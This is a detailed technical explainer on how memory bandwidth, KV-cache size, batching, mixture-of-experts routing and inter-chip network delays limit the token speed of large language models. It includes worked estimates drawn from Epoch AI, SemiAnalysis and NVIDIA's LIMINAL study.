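# Memory as the limit on the speed of large language models, and what faster memory would change

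## How a language model generates text and why memory can limit it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the passage, and runs the program again. Coding agents and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write everything this way. The program consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. A small model has billions of them, and the largest open models have trillions. To generate each piece of text, the chips have to fetch weights from memory, and on present hardware this often takes longer than the arithmetic, so forecasting how fast AI systems will run requires some knowledge of memory.

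### One request from start to finish

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words, spaces or punctuation marks. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec, uses a line from Poe as an example. Given "Once upon a midnight", the model assigns a high probability to "dreary". The software appends that token, and the model runs again on the longer line.

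The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention step, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the weights. For attention, the model computes a key and a value from each token. It compares the newest token with the key of every earlier token and mixes in the earlier tokens' values in proportion to how well their keys match. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again.

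A request begins with prefill, in which the model processes all the input tokens together, fills the cache with their keys and values, and produces the first token of the answer. Gschwind, in *AI*, an overview for ACM Queue, notes that this phase sets the time to first token, the wait before anything appears on the screen. In the next phase, decode, each pass through the model takes in only the newest token, adds its keys and values to the cache, reads the weights and the whole cache, and produces one more token. An answer of a thousand tokens needs about a thousand passes, which must run one after another because each starts from the token the previous pass produced. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory. The two phases differ so much that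 operators often run them on different servers.

The size of the cache follows from the design of the model:

cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention step. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, its cache takes up 131 kilobytes per token of context. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the total at 537 megabytes for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes (GB, billions of bytes) for about 128,000, which is more than the 16 GB of weights. A bigger model doesn't always have a bigger cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cache of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 at about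 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. This is smaller because the model compresses its keys and values and Epoch AI assumes one byte per number.

### Weights, and the share of them that a token uses

A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. A trillion weights therefore take up 2 terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes), 1 TB or 500 GB, respectively. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization. It reduces accuracy somewhat, often only slightly, and shrinks the amount of data to be read by the same proportion as the amount stored.

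Counting half a byte per weight slightly underestimates the size of a 4-bit model. In the 4-bit format that NVIDIA designed for its recent chips, every block of 16 weights also has an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average to about 4.5 bits per weight. Many models also mix formats. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open model with 284 billion parameters, keeps part of its weights at 4 bits and most of the others at 8, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026). Its weights would take up 142 GB at half a byte each, so their actual size must be larger.

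In a dense model such as Llama 3, every token uses every weight. Most leading open models now use a mixture of experts instead. In this design, a layer's feed-forward network consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all its weights, and its active parameters are those used for any one token. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) lists 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters and, according to Kimi's model card, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

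The memory capacity a model needs depends on its total parameters, since the next token may need any expert and, as Patel and Singh point out, all of them must stay in memory. The arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters. The number of weights read in each pass depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server running a single request reads only the active weights for each token. A busy server handles many requests in one pass and reads more of the weights, because their tokens go to different experts. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of the 256 experts in a layer for each token. If the picks were random, one token would use 3% of the layer's experts, 32 tokens would use about 64%, and 100 tokens about 96%. Epoch AI models busy servers, so it counts all trillion weights of Kimi K2.6 as read in every pass.

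### The memory beside the processor

A memory's capacity is the number of bytes it holds, and its bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move from it to the arithmetic units. Capacity divided by bandwidth gives the memory read time, which is how long it takes to read the entire contents once.

SRAM is memory built into the processor chip itself. It is very fast but takes up a lot of chip area per bit. DRAM is much denser and cheaper, and ordinary computers use it as main memory, in modules that plug into the circuit board. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM arranged so that far more data can flow at once. Flash, which is used in solid-state drives, holds the most data and delivers it the slowest. The table's SRAM figures are for Nvidia's Groq 3 chip and come from *The Token Economy Has a Speed Problem China Can’t Yet Solve*, by weijinresearch. The other figures come from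 a rough comparison by Ma and Patterson. The read times were calculated by simple division.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on one Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 150,000 GB/s | 3 microseconds |
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 29 milliseconds |
| One DDR5 module (ordinary DRAM) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes |

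HBM gets its bandwidth from the large number of wires connecting it to the processor. Each stack has a base die (a die is a single piece of silicon) with up to 16 DRAM dies on top, and vertical connections run through the dies. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count over a thousand wires between one HBM3E stack and the processor. A circuit board cannot carry wires that dense, so the manufacturer mounts the processor and stacks next to each other on an interposer, a thin layer that holds the fine wiring, and encloses everything in one package. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the same arrangement, based on a memory maker's presentation.

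This layout limits how much memory a package can hold. The stacks have to touch the edge of the processor, and Patel and colleagues explain that only two of the four edges are available, because the other two carry the links to the outside. The vertical connections also take up room. One of SK hynix's ordinary DRAM dies stores 85% more bits per square millimeter than its HBM3 die. Nvidia's Rubin package, for example, joins two processor dies to 288 GB of HBM4 with a bandwidth of 22 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Reading all 288 GB once takes 13 milliseconds.

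SRAM would remove the wait if a model fitted into it. But a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and each Groq 3 chip has half a gigabyte of SRAM, so the weights alone would need a thousand chips. Ma and Patterson write that Cerebras and Groq, two companies that built processors around SRAM, both had to add external DRAM later as models became too large for it.

### Arithmetic time and reading time

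The standard tool for deciding whether memory or arithmetic sets the speed is the roofline model. In its simplest form it is one line:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes read ÷ bandwidth)

An operation here is one multiplication or one addition. The rule uses the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can load the next weights while computing with the current ones. Epoch AI gives a second reason, that one time is often so much longer that adding the other would hardly change the result.

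Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs per byte it reads. The matching number for a chip is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. A task is memory-bound if its intensity is below the chip's number and compute-bound if it is above. For Nvidia's B200, imec uses figures of 2.25 million billion operations per second at 16 bits and 8 TB per second, or about 280 operations per byte.

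A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns is a modest size for a language model. In decode with a single request, the chip multiplies this matrix by the vector of one token. Each of the 16.8 million weights is used in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 33.6 million operations. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 33.6 million bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte when it could do 280. On a B200, reading the weights takes about 4.2 microseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.015, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

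The same job does two operations per byte at 8 bits and four at 4 bits. The gap stays about as wide, because recent chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers. The 4-bit balance point of Nvidia's GB200 rack is 1,250 operations per byte, based on the specifications Epoch AI lists. Going from 16 bits to 4 still makes decode up to four times faster, because there are only a quarter as many bytes to read.

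In prefill, by contrast, the chip can process many tokens at once. If the input has 4,096 tokens, it multiplies the same matrix by 4,096 vectors and uses each weight 4,096 times per reading. Imec calculates that this comes to 1,365 operations per byte, including the inputs and outputs that also have to move, which is well above the balance point. The arithmetic takes about 61 microseconds, while moving the data takes about 13.

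Operators get part of this benefit in decode by batching, which means running many users' requests through the weights in one pass. For the matrix above, a B200 would reach its balance point at a batch of roughly 330 requests. Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches because the requests are spread across the experts. A batch of 320 on DeepSeek-R1 gives each expert only ten tokens on average, according to a formula from NVIDIA. Batching also doesn't reduce reads of the KV cache, because each request uses only its own cache. The amount of cache data read therefore grows in proportion to the number of users and the length of their contexts.

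The imbalance has grown over time. Between 2012 and 2022, Ma and Patterson report, the arithmetic rate of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold. (They measured 64-bit arithmetic, which language models do not use, but the direction is the same.)

Real systems fall short of the roofline limit, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with bandwidth. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* describes running that model on older AMD chips with no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. Limited bandwidth slowed the chips, but they also spent time unpacking the 4-bit weights, sorting tokens by expert and synchronizing between layers.

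### Per-user speed and system throughput

"Tokens per second" can mean two things that are often confused. Per-user speed is how fast a single request receives tokens once the answer has begun. SemiAnalysis' benchmark glossary entry *Interactivity* gives the example of 50 tokens per second, or one token about every 20 milliseconds. System throughput is how fast a machine produces tokens for all its users together. A larger batch usually raises throughput because more requests share each reading of the weights, but each user may then get tokens more slowly, as SemiAnalysis' *Throughput* notes.

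This trade-off can be steep. SemiAnalysis measured it by testing recent models of the Kimi K2 family on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

| Requests at once | Per-user speed (tokens/s) | Throughput per chip (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,203 | 64 | 8,980 |
| about 167 | 103 | 1,545 |
| about 27 | 141 | 733 |

Going from 64 to 141 tokens per second makes each user's answer 2.2 times faster but cuts each chip's throughput by a factor of 12. The per-chip figures appear to include input tokens, so they can't be compared directly with counts of written tokens. At the slowest setting, the system writes about 77,000 tokens per second across 1,203 requests, but each agent gets only 64 tokens per second.

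According to imec, the curve gets its typical shape from the two kinds of reading, of weights and of caches. While the batch is small, another user slows the others only a little, because the system has to read the weights anyway. Once the caches make up most of the traffic, each additional user slows everyone down and adds hardly any output.

AI companies sell different points on this curve at different prices. Some offer a "fast mode" with about 2.5 times the speed at 6 times the price, which Reiner Pope attributes mainly to a smaller batch, according to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of notes on his lecture. Faster memory leaves operators with the same choice. If bandwidth doubled, a company whose servers are memory-bound could give every user up to twice the speed, or keep the same speed and serve more users on each chip.

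## Estimating token speed from model size and memory bandwidth

A forecaster can estimate a model's token speed from a few published numbers: the sizes of its weights and KV cache, and the memory bandwidth and arithmetic rate of the chips. The method applies the roofline rule to one complete pass through the model. The result is an upper limit, and real servers often run far below it, so the last step is to correct the estimate using measurements.

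### The calculation

For a server in decode with a batch of B requests, the steps are:

bytes per pass = weight bytes read + B × cache bytes read per request

reading time = bytes per pass ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = B × operations per token ÷ operations per second

time per token = the larger of the reading time and the arithmetic time

Per-user speed is 1 divided by the time per token, and system throughput is B times that. Each active weight takes two operations per token, and attention adds more as the context grows. If several chips share the model, their bandwidths and arithmetic rates each add up. The cache gets longer while the model writes, so a fair average context is the input length plus half the output length. Chip makers' datasheets often print an arithmetic rate for matrices specially pruned to be sparse, and *How fast can an LLM go?*, a worked guide last updated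 in July 2026, halves that figure to get the usable rate.

The simplest case is one user on one chip. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) calculates the minimum time per token for Mistral 7B, a small dense model, on an RTX 4090 gaming card. Generating each token requires reading 14.2 GB of 16-bit weights, and the card reads about 1,008 GB per second, so a token takes at least 14.1 milliseconds (ms). The author's program took 15.4 ms per token, or about 65 tokens per second.

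With more users, the caches add substantially to the data read in each pass. *How fast can an LLM go?* gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 8 bits on two H100 chips, with 64 users who each send 1,024 tokens and get 1,024 back. The weights are 69.3 GB, and the 64 caches together average 16.1 GB. At 6.7 TB per second, a pass takes 12.75 ms, which gives each user 78 tokens per second and the system about 5,000. The arithmetic for the weights would take only about 2.2 ms, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

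### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI made the same calculation in May 2026 for a much larger system, as part of an estimate of the world's inference capacity. It used Kimi K2.6, a model with 1 trillion weights at 4 bits, or 500 GB, running on one GB200 NVL72 rack. The rack's 72 chips together hold 13.4 TB of HBM, read 576 TB per second and perform 720 million billion 4-bit operations per second. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so the average context during decode is about 8,500 tokens.

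Reading the weights takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s, or 0.87 ms per pass. For the cache, Epoch AI counts 512 compressed numbers per layer for every token, at one byte each. NVIDIA (2026) lists 61 layers for this model, so a context of 8,500 tokens comes to 265 megabytes. (The article prints "MiB", a unit about 5% larger, but its inputs give megabytes.) The count leaves out 64 numbers per layer that record each token's position, and with those the cache would be 299 megabytes. Using Epoch AI's figure, each user adds 0.46 microseconds:

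reading time per pass = 0.87 ms + B × 0.00046 ms

The 32 billion active weights need 64 billion operations per token, which take 0.09 microseconds. Attention needs about 68 billion more, because each of the 64 heads in each of the 61 layers goes through all 8,500 earlier tokens twice, once to compare keys and once to mix values. The rack does the attention operations at 8 bits and half the speed of the weight operations, so they take 0.19 microseconds. In total, the arithmetic takes 0.28 microseconds per user per pass.

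Epoch AI's article gives this quantity as 0.3 ms per user in one place and 0.5 ms in another. The recalculation supports 0.3 ms, but as the total for 1,000 output tokens, whereas the article gives it as the time for each decoding step. The 0.5 ms figure appears to be a mistake, since it is the time per user for reading the cache.

In decode, each extra user adds 0.46 microseconds of memory reading and 0.28 microseconds of arithmetic, so at this context length reading takes longer than arithmetic at any batch size.

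### The batch size at which arithmetic takes over

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a general formula for the batch size at which a dense model with short contexts reaches the balance point between reading and arithmetic:

critical batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

This comes to about 300 on recent Nvidia chips. Increasing the batch size up to that point makes tokens cheaper without slowing anyone down. Increasing it further slows every user and saves no money, so Erdil would send the extra requests to another copy of the model.

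A mixture of experts needs a larger batch. In a blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, the chip designer Reiner Pope estimates the batch size by multiplying 300 by the ratio of total to active parameters. He gets about 2,400 for a DeepSeek model by assuming that 32 of its 256 experts are active, but DeepSeek-V3 and R1 use 8. The parameter counts he quotes, 700 billion total and 37 billion active, give about 5,700. For Kimi K2.6 on the GB200 rack, the result is about 9,800. The rule ignores the cache, so it only works for short contexts. At a batch size of 9,800, Kimi's caches would add 2.6 TB of reading to each pass, five times as much as the weights.

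Epoch AI nevertheless finds a crossover at about 870 users, because it counts prefill as well. Many servers use chunked prefill, which splits new inputs into pieces and processes them during decode passes, when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Prefill for an 8,000-token input takes about 1 ms of arithmetic on the rack and almost no reading. By Epoch AI's figures, serving B requests from start to finish takes 1.5 ms × B of arithmetic and 869 ms + 0.5 ms × B of reading, which are equal at B = 869.

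Correcting the decode arithmetic time from 0.5 ms to 0.3 ms raises the crossover to about 1,090, and using unrounded values in the calculation gives about 980. For inputs of 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI puts the crossover at 130, while the same formulas give about 175. Part of this difference may come from Epoch AI's more detailed rule for how attention overlaps with other work.

| Input length | Arithmetic per user, whole request | Cache reading per user, whole request | Crossover, Epoch AI | Crossover, recalculated |
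|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1.34 ms | 0.46 ms | about 870 users | about 980 users |
| 25,000 tokens | 6.35 ms | 1.38 ms | about 130 users | about 175 users |

The crossover falls so steeply because the computation for attention in prefill grows with the square of the input length, while cache reading in decode grows only linearly. On a rack that handles both phases, long inputs therefore quickly use up the spare arithmetic capacity, after which faster memory would add little throughput. If the operator runs prefill on separate machines, the decode machines have no such crossover and stay limited by memory.

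### Small batches read only some of the experts

The 0.87 ms for weights is too long for small batches, which don't need all 500 GB. With random routing, the expected share of a layer's experts that a batch uses is, following Erdil:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − experts per token ÷ total experts)^B

Kimi K2.6 routes each token to 8 of its 384 experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. In each pass, the server reads about 16 GB of weights for a single request, about 99 GB for 10 requests, and about 440 GB for 100. At a few hundred requests, it reads nearly all the weights.

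In Kimi K2.6, unlike in a dense model, almost every request from the first hundred or so users needs new experts, which makes the pass longer. Real routing isn't random, and requests on similar subjects may share experts. If they do, the server reads less than the formula predicts.

### From datasheet to measured speed

Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 benchmark runs published by SemiAnalysis to find out how far real systems fall short of it. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, on various numbers and types of Nvidia chips. The uncorrected formula overestimated performance by a factor of 5 on average, though by less at high throughput.

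Epoch AI then added three corrections and chose values for them that best matched the measured times. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and every pass took an extra 5 ms regardless of batch size. Epoch AI could estimate the three values separately because the fixed delay matters most in small batches, while the two efficiencies matter most when memory reads or arithmetic take a long time.

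The next table applies these values to decoding on the GB200 rack, with 8,500 tokens of context and one token per pass. The corrected time is 5 ms plus the reading time divided by 0.3.

| Users at once | Data read per pass | Per-user speed from the datasheet (tokens/s) | Per-user speed, corrected (tokens/s) | Throughput, corrected (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | about 35,000 | 196 | 196 |
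| 10 | 102 GB | 5,600 | 179 | 1,790 |
| 100 | 466 GB | 1,235 | 130 | 13,000 |
| 870 | 731 GB | 790 | 108 | 94,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,295 GB | 445 | 80 | 240,000 |

The datasheet estimate is useless for a single user on a rack and too high by a factor of five or six for thousands of users. Most of the error at the top of the table comes from the fixed 5 ms per token, which would limit each user to 200 tokens per second even if memory were infinitely fast. Doubling the bandwidth would raise per-user speed by about 21% at 100 users and 43% at 3,000.

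The corrected formula still seems somewhat optimistic. For batches of about 27, 167 and 1,203 requests in SemiAnalysis's GB200 test, it predicts 158, 124 and 103 tokens per second for each user, but the measured speeds were 141, 103 and 64. Those runs may have divided the rack between prefill and decode, so the comparison is rough.

The corrections also raise the number of users at which arithmetic takes longer than reading memory, because Epoch AI discounts bandwidth much more heavily than arithmetic. With an 8,000-token input, this crossover comes at about 5,400 users, compared with 980 using datasheet values.

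How much to discount depends on the system. The Mistral program mentioned above reached about 90% of the theoretical speed on a single card. In the same author's tests of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, efficiency fell from 82% of the peak with 16-bit weights to 58% with 4.5-bit weights. Cutting the data by a factor of 3.6 therefore made the model only about 2.6 times faster. For servers with several chips, *How fast can an LLM go?* found that most benchmark results were between 20% and 50% of the theoretical value.

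Epoch AI's formula has no separate term for data moving between chips, so its 30% and 5 ms include that time, and the 30% doesn't measure the efficiency of the memory chips alone. Using the 30% and also subtracting network delays counts part of the loss twice. Erdil models communication separately and assumes 75% bandwidth efficiency.

### Why large providers pay less per token

A rack costs the same per hour whether it serves one user or thousands. In the table above, going from 1 user to 870 multiplies the rack's output by about 480 and cuts each user's speed by less than half. The cost per token falls by the same factor.

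Erdil described this advantage in 2023, in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*. The example was a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights, all used for every token, running on 20 H100 chips. Reading the weights took 27 ms per token and the arithmetic took 0.05 ms, so a single user would keep the arithmetic units busy 0.2% of the time. With 100 users, they would be busy at most 20% of the time.

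The post estimates that a provider needs at least 144,000 customers, or perhaps a million to run well around the clock. This assumes that good utilization takes 1,000 simultaneous users and that each person uses the service for 10 minutes a day, though by the post's own timings about 500 simultaneous users would be enough. Someone running the same model alone might pay a thousand times as much per token as a large provider does.

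Collecting a large batch doesn't require long waits. In his Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope explains that a server can start a new pass about every 20 ms with whatever requests are ready, so a request waits at most 20 ms before its first pass. That interval is roughly the memory read time of several generations of HBM. At that pace, a batch of 2,000 produces around 128,000 tokens per second. Pope compares this with the hundreds of millions per second that Google had reported for Gemini. By this estimate, a provider needs about a thousandth of Gemini's traffic to fill one system.

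But the savings level off, because batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic or the cache reads per token. Once those make up most of the cost, a provider with ten times the customers has little advantage on a given model. For the same reason, Pope expects that a "slow mode", in which users wait minutes for a lower price, would save little.

With sparser models, a provider must serve more users at once to spread out the work of reading the weights, which favors the biggest providers. Longer contexts reduce this advantage because more of the memory traffic is then cache reads, which users can share only if their inputs begin with the same text.

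### Common errors

The most common mistake is to quote total throughput as the speed each user gets. Epoch AI's final estimate for the rack is about 400,000 output tokens per second across all users, including a gain from speculative decoding, with a requirement that each user get at least 35. An agent writing 10,000 tokens would finish in 25 ms at the total rate, but at 35 tokens per second it takes nearly five minutes.

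Another is to count the weights and leave out the context. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates the context length at which a server reads as many bytes of cache as of weights:

break-even context = weight bytes ÷ (B × cache bytes per token)

For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, the key-value cache is as large as the weights when each user's context reaches 427,000 tokens with one user, 13,400 with 32 users and 1,700 with 256. With a context of 128,000 tokens, an estimate from the weights alone is 30% too fast for one user and too fast by a factor of more than ten for 32 users.

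A forecaster also cannot guess the size of the cache from the size of the model. *RoofLang* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated several recent models on 64 GB300 chips, using the largest tested batch that fitted in memory for each. With 64,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) had to read 0.08 GiB of weights and cache per output token. GLM-5.3 has fewer than half as many parameters but had to read 0.42 GiB, and DeepSeek's peak throughput was 3.5 times higher. The simulated throughputs are upper limits because the simulation assumes perfectly balanced experts and perfect overlap.

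The formula needs the number of cache bytes the server reads per token, which can be far smaller than the number it stores. In the same simulation, GLM-5.3 stores 2.9 GiB per request at this length but reads only 0.25 GiB per token, because its attention selects part of the context. The amount read determines how fast users get their tokens, while the amount stored limits how many users fit in memory.

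Finally, people mix up total and active parameters. *How fast can an LLM go?* calls active parameters the number that matters for mixture-of-experts models. That is right for arithmetic and for a server handling a single request, but the weights a busy server reads depend on total parameters. For Kimi K2.6, using the 32 billion active parameters would give a weight-reading time of 0.03 ms instead of 0.87 ms, an underestimate by a factor of about 31. Using all trillion parameters for the arithmetic overstates the work on the weights by the same factor and can make a memory-bound server look compute-bound.

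## Allowing for network delays and cost

The estimate for the GB200 rack added up the bandwidth of 72 chips as if they were one large chip. But the chips have to exchange results many times for every token, and faster memory doesn't shorten these exchanges. They probably account for part of the fixed 5 ms per pass in Epoch AI's fit. They also affect the cost of speed. An operator can generate each token faster by spreading the model over more chips, until the extra communication takes more time than the added chips save.

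### Dividing a model among chips

A large model needs many chips partly because it doesn't fit on one. Llama 405B, the largest dense model in Meta's Llama 3 family, takes up 405 GB at 8 bits, and its caches need more. *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA Research study of how fast decode could get, calculates that one user with 64,000 tokens of context adds 15.75 GB. Serving 32 such users takes at least 881 GB.

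The other reason is speed, which depends on how the operator divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits every layer, so each chip holds a slice of each weight matrix and all the chips read their slices at the same time. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip several whole layers, and a token passes through the chips one after another.

Suppose Llama 405B is split across eight chips that each read 4 TB per second. With tensor parallelism, the chips read all 405 GB together in 12.7 ms, which allows 79 tokens per second. In a pipeline, each chip also needs 12.7 ms to read its share, but it can't start on a token until the previous chip has finished, so a token takes 101 ms and the user gets about 10 tokens per second. The pipeline can have the same system throughput, because its eight chips can work on eight different batches at once. A pipeline therefore lets an operator run a bigger model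 without shortening the wait for each token.

Tensor parallelism adds network delays. Each chip computes only part of a result, so the chips must add up their parts and send the total to every chip before the next step can begin. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens several times in every layer. Mixture-of-experts models usually also put different experts on different chips, in which case a token's data has to travel to its experts and back.

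Fast links are therefore essential. In an NVL72 rack, they carry 1.8 TB per second for each chip, about 36 times as much as the network between ordinary eight-chip servers, according to SemiAnalysis. When 4 chips share the 384 experts of Kimi K2.5, each chip holds 96. With 16 chips, each holds 24 and has less to read, but exchanges between chips take up more of the total time.

### NVIDIA's limit study

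LIMINAL extends the roofline rule with a term for these delays:

time per token = the larger of (arithmetic time, reading time) + exchange delay

exchange delay = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + pipeline stages × time per hop

The network delay adds to the other times because the chips have to wait for each other's results. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer. Each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds in a group of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in a larger group, and a hop between pipeline stages takes 0.1 microseconds. They leave out software overhead and assume that the chips always fetch data in time, so their results are upper limits on speed.

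The study compares several hypothetical chips. The first resembles one die of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with 96 GB of HBM3-class memory at 4 TB per second. The others replace that memory with HBM4, with DRAM stacked on the processor, or with SRAM. A group of 128 chips of the first kind has a total bandwidth of 512 TB per second, slightly less than one GB200 rack.

Llama 405B has 126 layers, so the exchange delay on 128 chips is:

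126 layers × 3 exchanges × 1.5 microseconds = 567 microseconds, or about 0.57 ms

Even with infinitely fast memory, each user would therefore get at most 1,760 tokens per second. The study also includes a wafer-sized chip, on which an exchange could take as little as 0.8 microseconds. That would reduce the delay to 0.30 ms and raise the limit to about 3,300 tokens per second.

The next table applies the equation to Llama 405B at 8 bits, with one user, a short context and 128 chips sharing each layer. The speeds are calculated from the study's inputs, not copied from its results.

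| Memory | Capacity per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Tokens/s, 1.5 µs per exchange | Tokens/s, 0.8 µs | Tokens/s, 0.2 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 class | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 740 | 910 | 1,150 |
| HBM4 | 192 GB | 18 TB/s | 1,350 | 2,090 | 3,980 |
| Stacked DRAM | 36 GB | 30 TB/s | 1,490 | 2,450 | 5,520 |
| SRAM | 0.5 GB | 117 TB/s | 1,680 | 3,040 | 9,740 |
| Infinitely fast | | | 1,760 | 3,310 | 13,200 |

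(The SRAM system needs about 800 chips to hold the weights. They would form a pipeline of several groups, so only 128 of them work on any one layer.)

If each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds, going from 4 to 18 TB per second makes the model 1.8 times faster, and going from 18 to 117 adds only another 25%. Davies and colleagues report a larger gain, about 3 times the speed for 4 times the bandwidth. The equation gives that result if an exchange takes 0.2 microseconds, the value they use when they test the effect of bandwidth alone, but only 1.8 times the speed if it takes 1.5. A forecaster who uses the "3 times" figure is therefore also assuming a very fast network.

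A large group of chips can be faster than a small one even when its exchanges are slow. With HBM3-class memory, the study finds that 128 chips are faster than 8 even if each exchange in the larger group takes 10 microseconds. The equation gives speeds of about 220 tokens per second for 128 chips and 80 for 8. With memory at 30 TB per second, the larger group is faster only if its exchanges take less than about 4.4 microseconds. As memory gets faster, the network must also improve for the additional chips to be useful.

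### How the results changed between versions

The first version of LIMINAL gave Llama 405B a limit of 776 tokens per second on 128 HBM3-class chips with a 4,000-token context, and 743 with a 128,000-token context. Later slides in *Serving Intelligence* by Sankaralingam, a co-author of LIMINAL, give 780. But the limit for DeepSeek-V3 rose from about 660 to 2,400 tokens per second on 128 chips, and from 52 to 522 on 8 chips.

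The first version appears to assume that every token requires reading all of DeepSeek's weights, even for a single user. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so the exchange delay is 0.27 ms. Reading all its roughly 670 billion weights at 8 bits takes another 1.3 ms, for about 630 tokens per second. Sankaralingam's slides use 61 billion active parameters, which the chips can read in 0.12 ms, for about 2,500 tokens per second. The new figure is correct for a single request, and it overturns the first version's conclusion that no HBM3 system could serve DeepSeek-V3 at 1,000 tokens per second with a long context.

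The slides add limits of 2,600 for Kimi K2 and 5,000 for GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. In their revised abstract, Davies and colleagues conclude that going much beyond 10,000 will take new algorithms as well as better hardware. In the worked example, for instance, 128 chips running Llama 405B at 10,000 tokens per second would have to finish each exchange in under 0.26 microseconds, even if reading took no time. The algorithms the researchers have in mind would shrink the model or its context, or produce several tokens in parallel.

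The abstract reports an average error of 7.6% compared with models running on existing hardware. This supports the form of the equation, but it is weaker evidence for the projections, which assume exchange times taken from fast specialized chips. A forecast for ordinary servers needs a measured delay instead.

### What the last bit of speed costs

Batching reduces each user's speed only slightly on these systems too. With 100 users and 4,000 tokens of context each, Llama 405B's caches add about 106 GB to its 405 GB of weights. By LIMINAL's equation, each user's speed on the HBM3-class system falls from about 735 to 640 tokens per second, but the system produces 87 times as many tokens in total. Sankaralingam says, more cautiously, that accepting 5% to 10% less speed makes a system more than five times as efficient.

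The savings continue as the operator adds users, until the memory is full. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the 128 chips then produce 16,000 tokens per second in total for Llama 405B, but each user gets only about 42. Nearly all the study's HBM3 systems run close to that speed when they are full and the context is long, because a chip needs 24 ms to read 96 GB at 4 TB per second, which allows about 42 passes per second however many chips there are. An operator who fills the memory to lower the cost per token therefore gives each user a speed that depends mainly on the ratio of memory bandwidth to capacity.

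Erdil asks a related question: what is the fastest speed available at a given cost per token? Erdil's simplest model with several chips covers dense models and short contexts:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + the larger of (reading time, arithmetic time)

time per exchange = 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1)

The main difference from LIMINAL is that an exchange takes longer when more chips are involved. The formula starts from a delay of about 1 microsecond for a message between neighboring chips and assumes messages travel around rings. It counts four exchanges per layer, one for each matrix multiplication that must wait for the previous one.

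More chips shorten the reading time but lengthen the exchanges, so there is a best number of chips even for someone who doesn't care about cost:

best number of chips = (reading time on one chip ÷ (layers × exchanges per layer × 1 microsecond))^(2/3)

For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, one H100 takes 41.8 ms to read the weights, and the divisor is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 ms. The best number of chips is about 26. With that many, the exchanges take 2.6 ms and reading the weights takes 1.6 ms, so the top speed is about 236 tokens per second.

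Doubling the memory bandwidth in this example raises the top speed by 31%, to about 310, because the best number of chips drops to 16 and reading memory is only part of the delay. Halving the time per message instead raises the top speed by 54%, to about 364. When many chips share a model, the minimum time per token varies roughly with the cube root of the memory's reading time but with the two-thirds power of the network delay, so at the highest speeds, improving the network raises speed more than improving the memory by the same factor.

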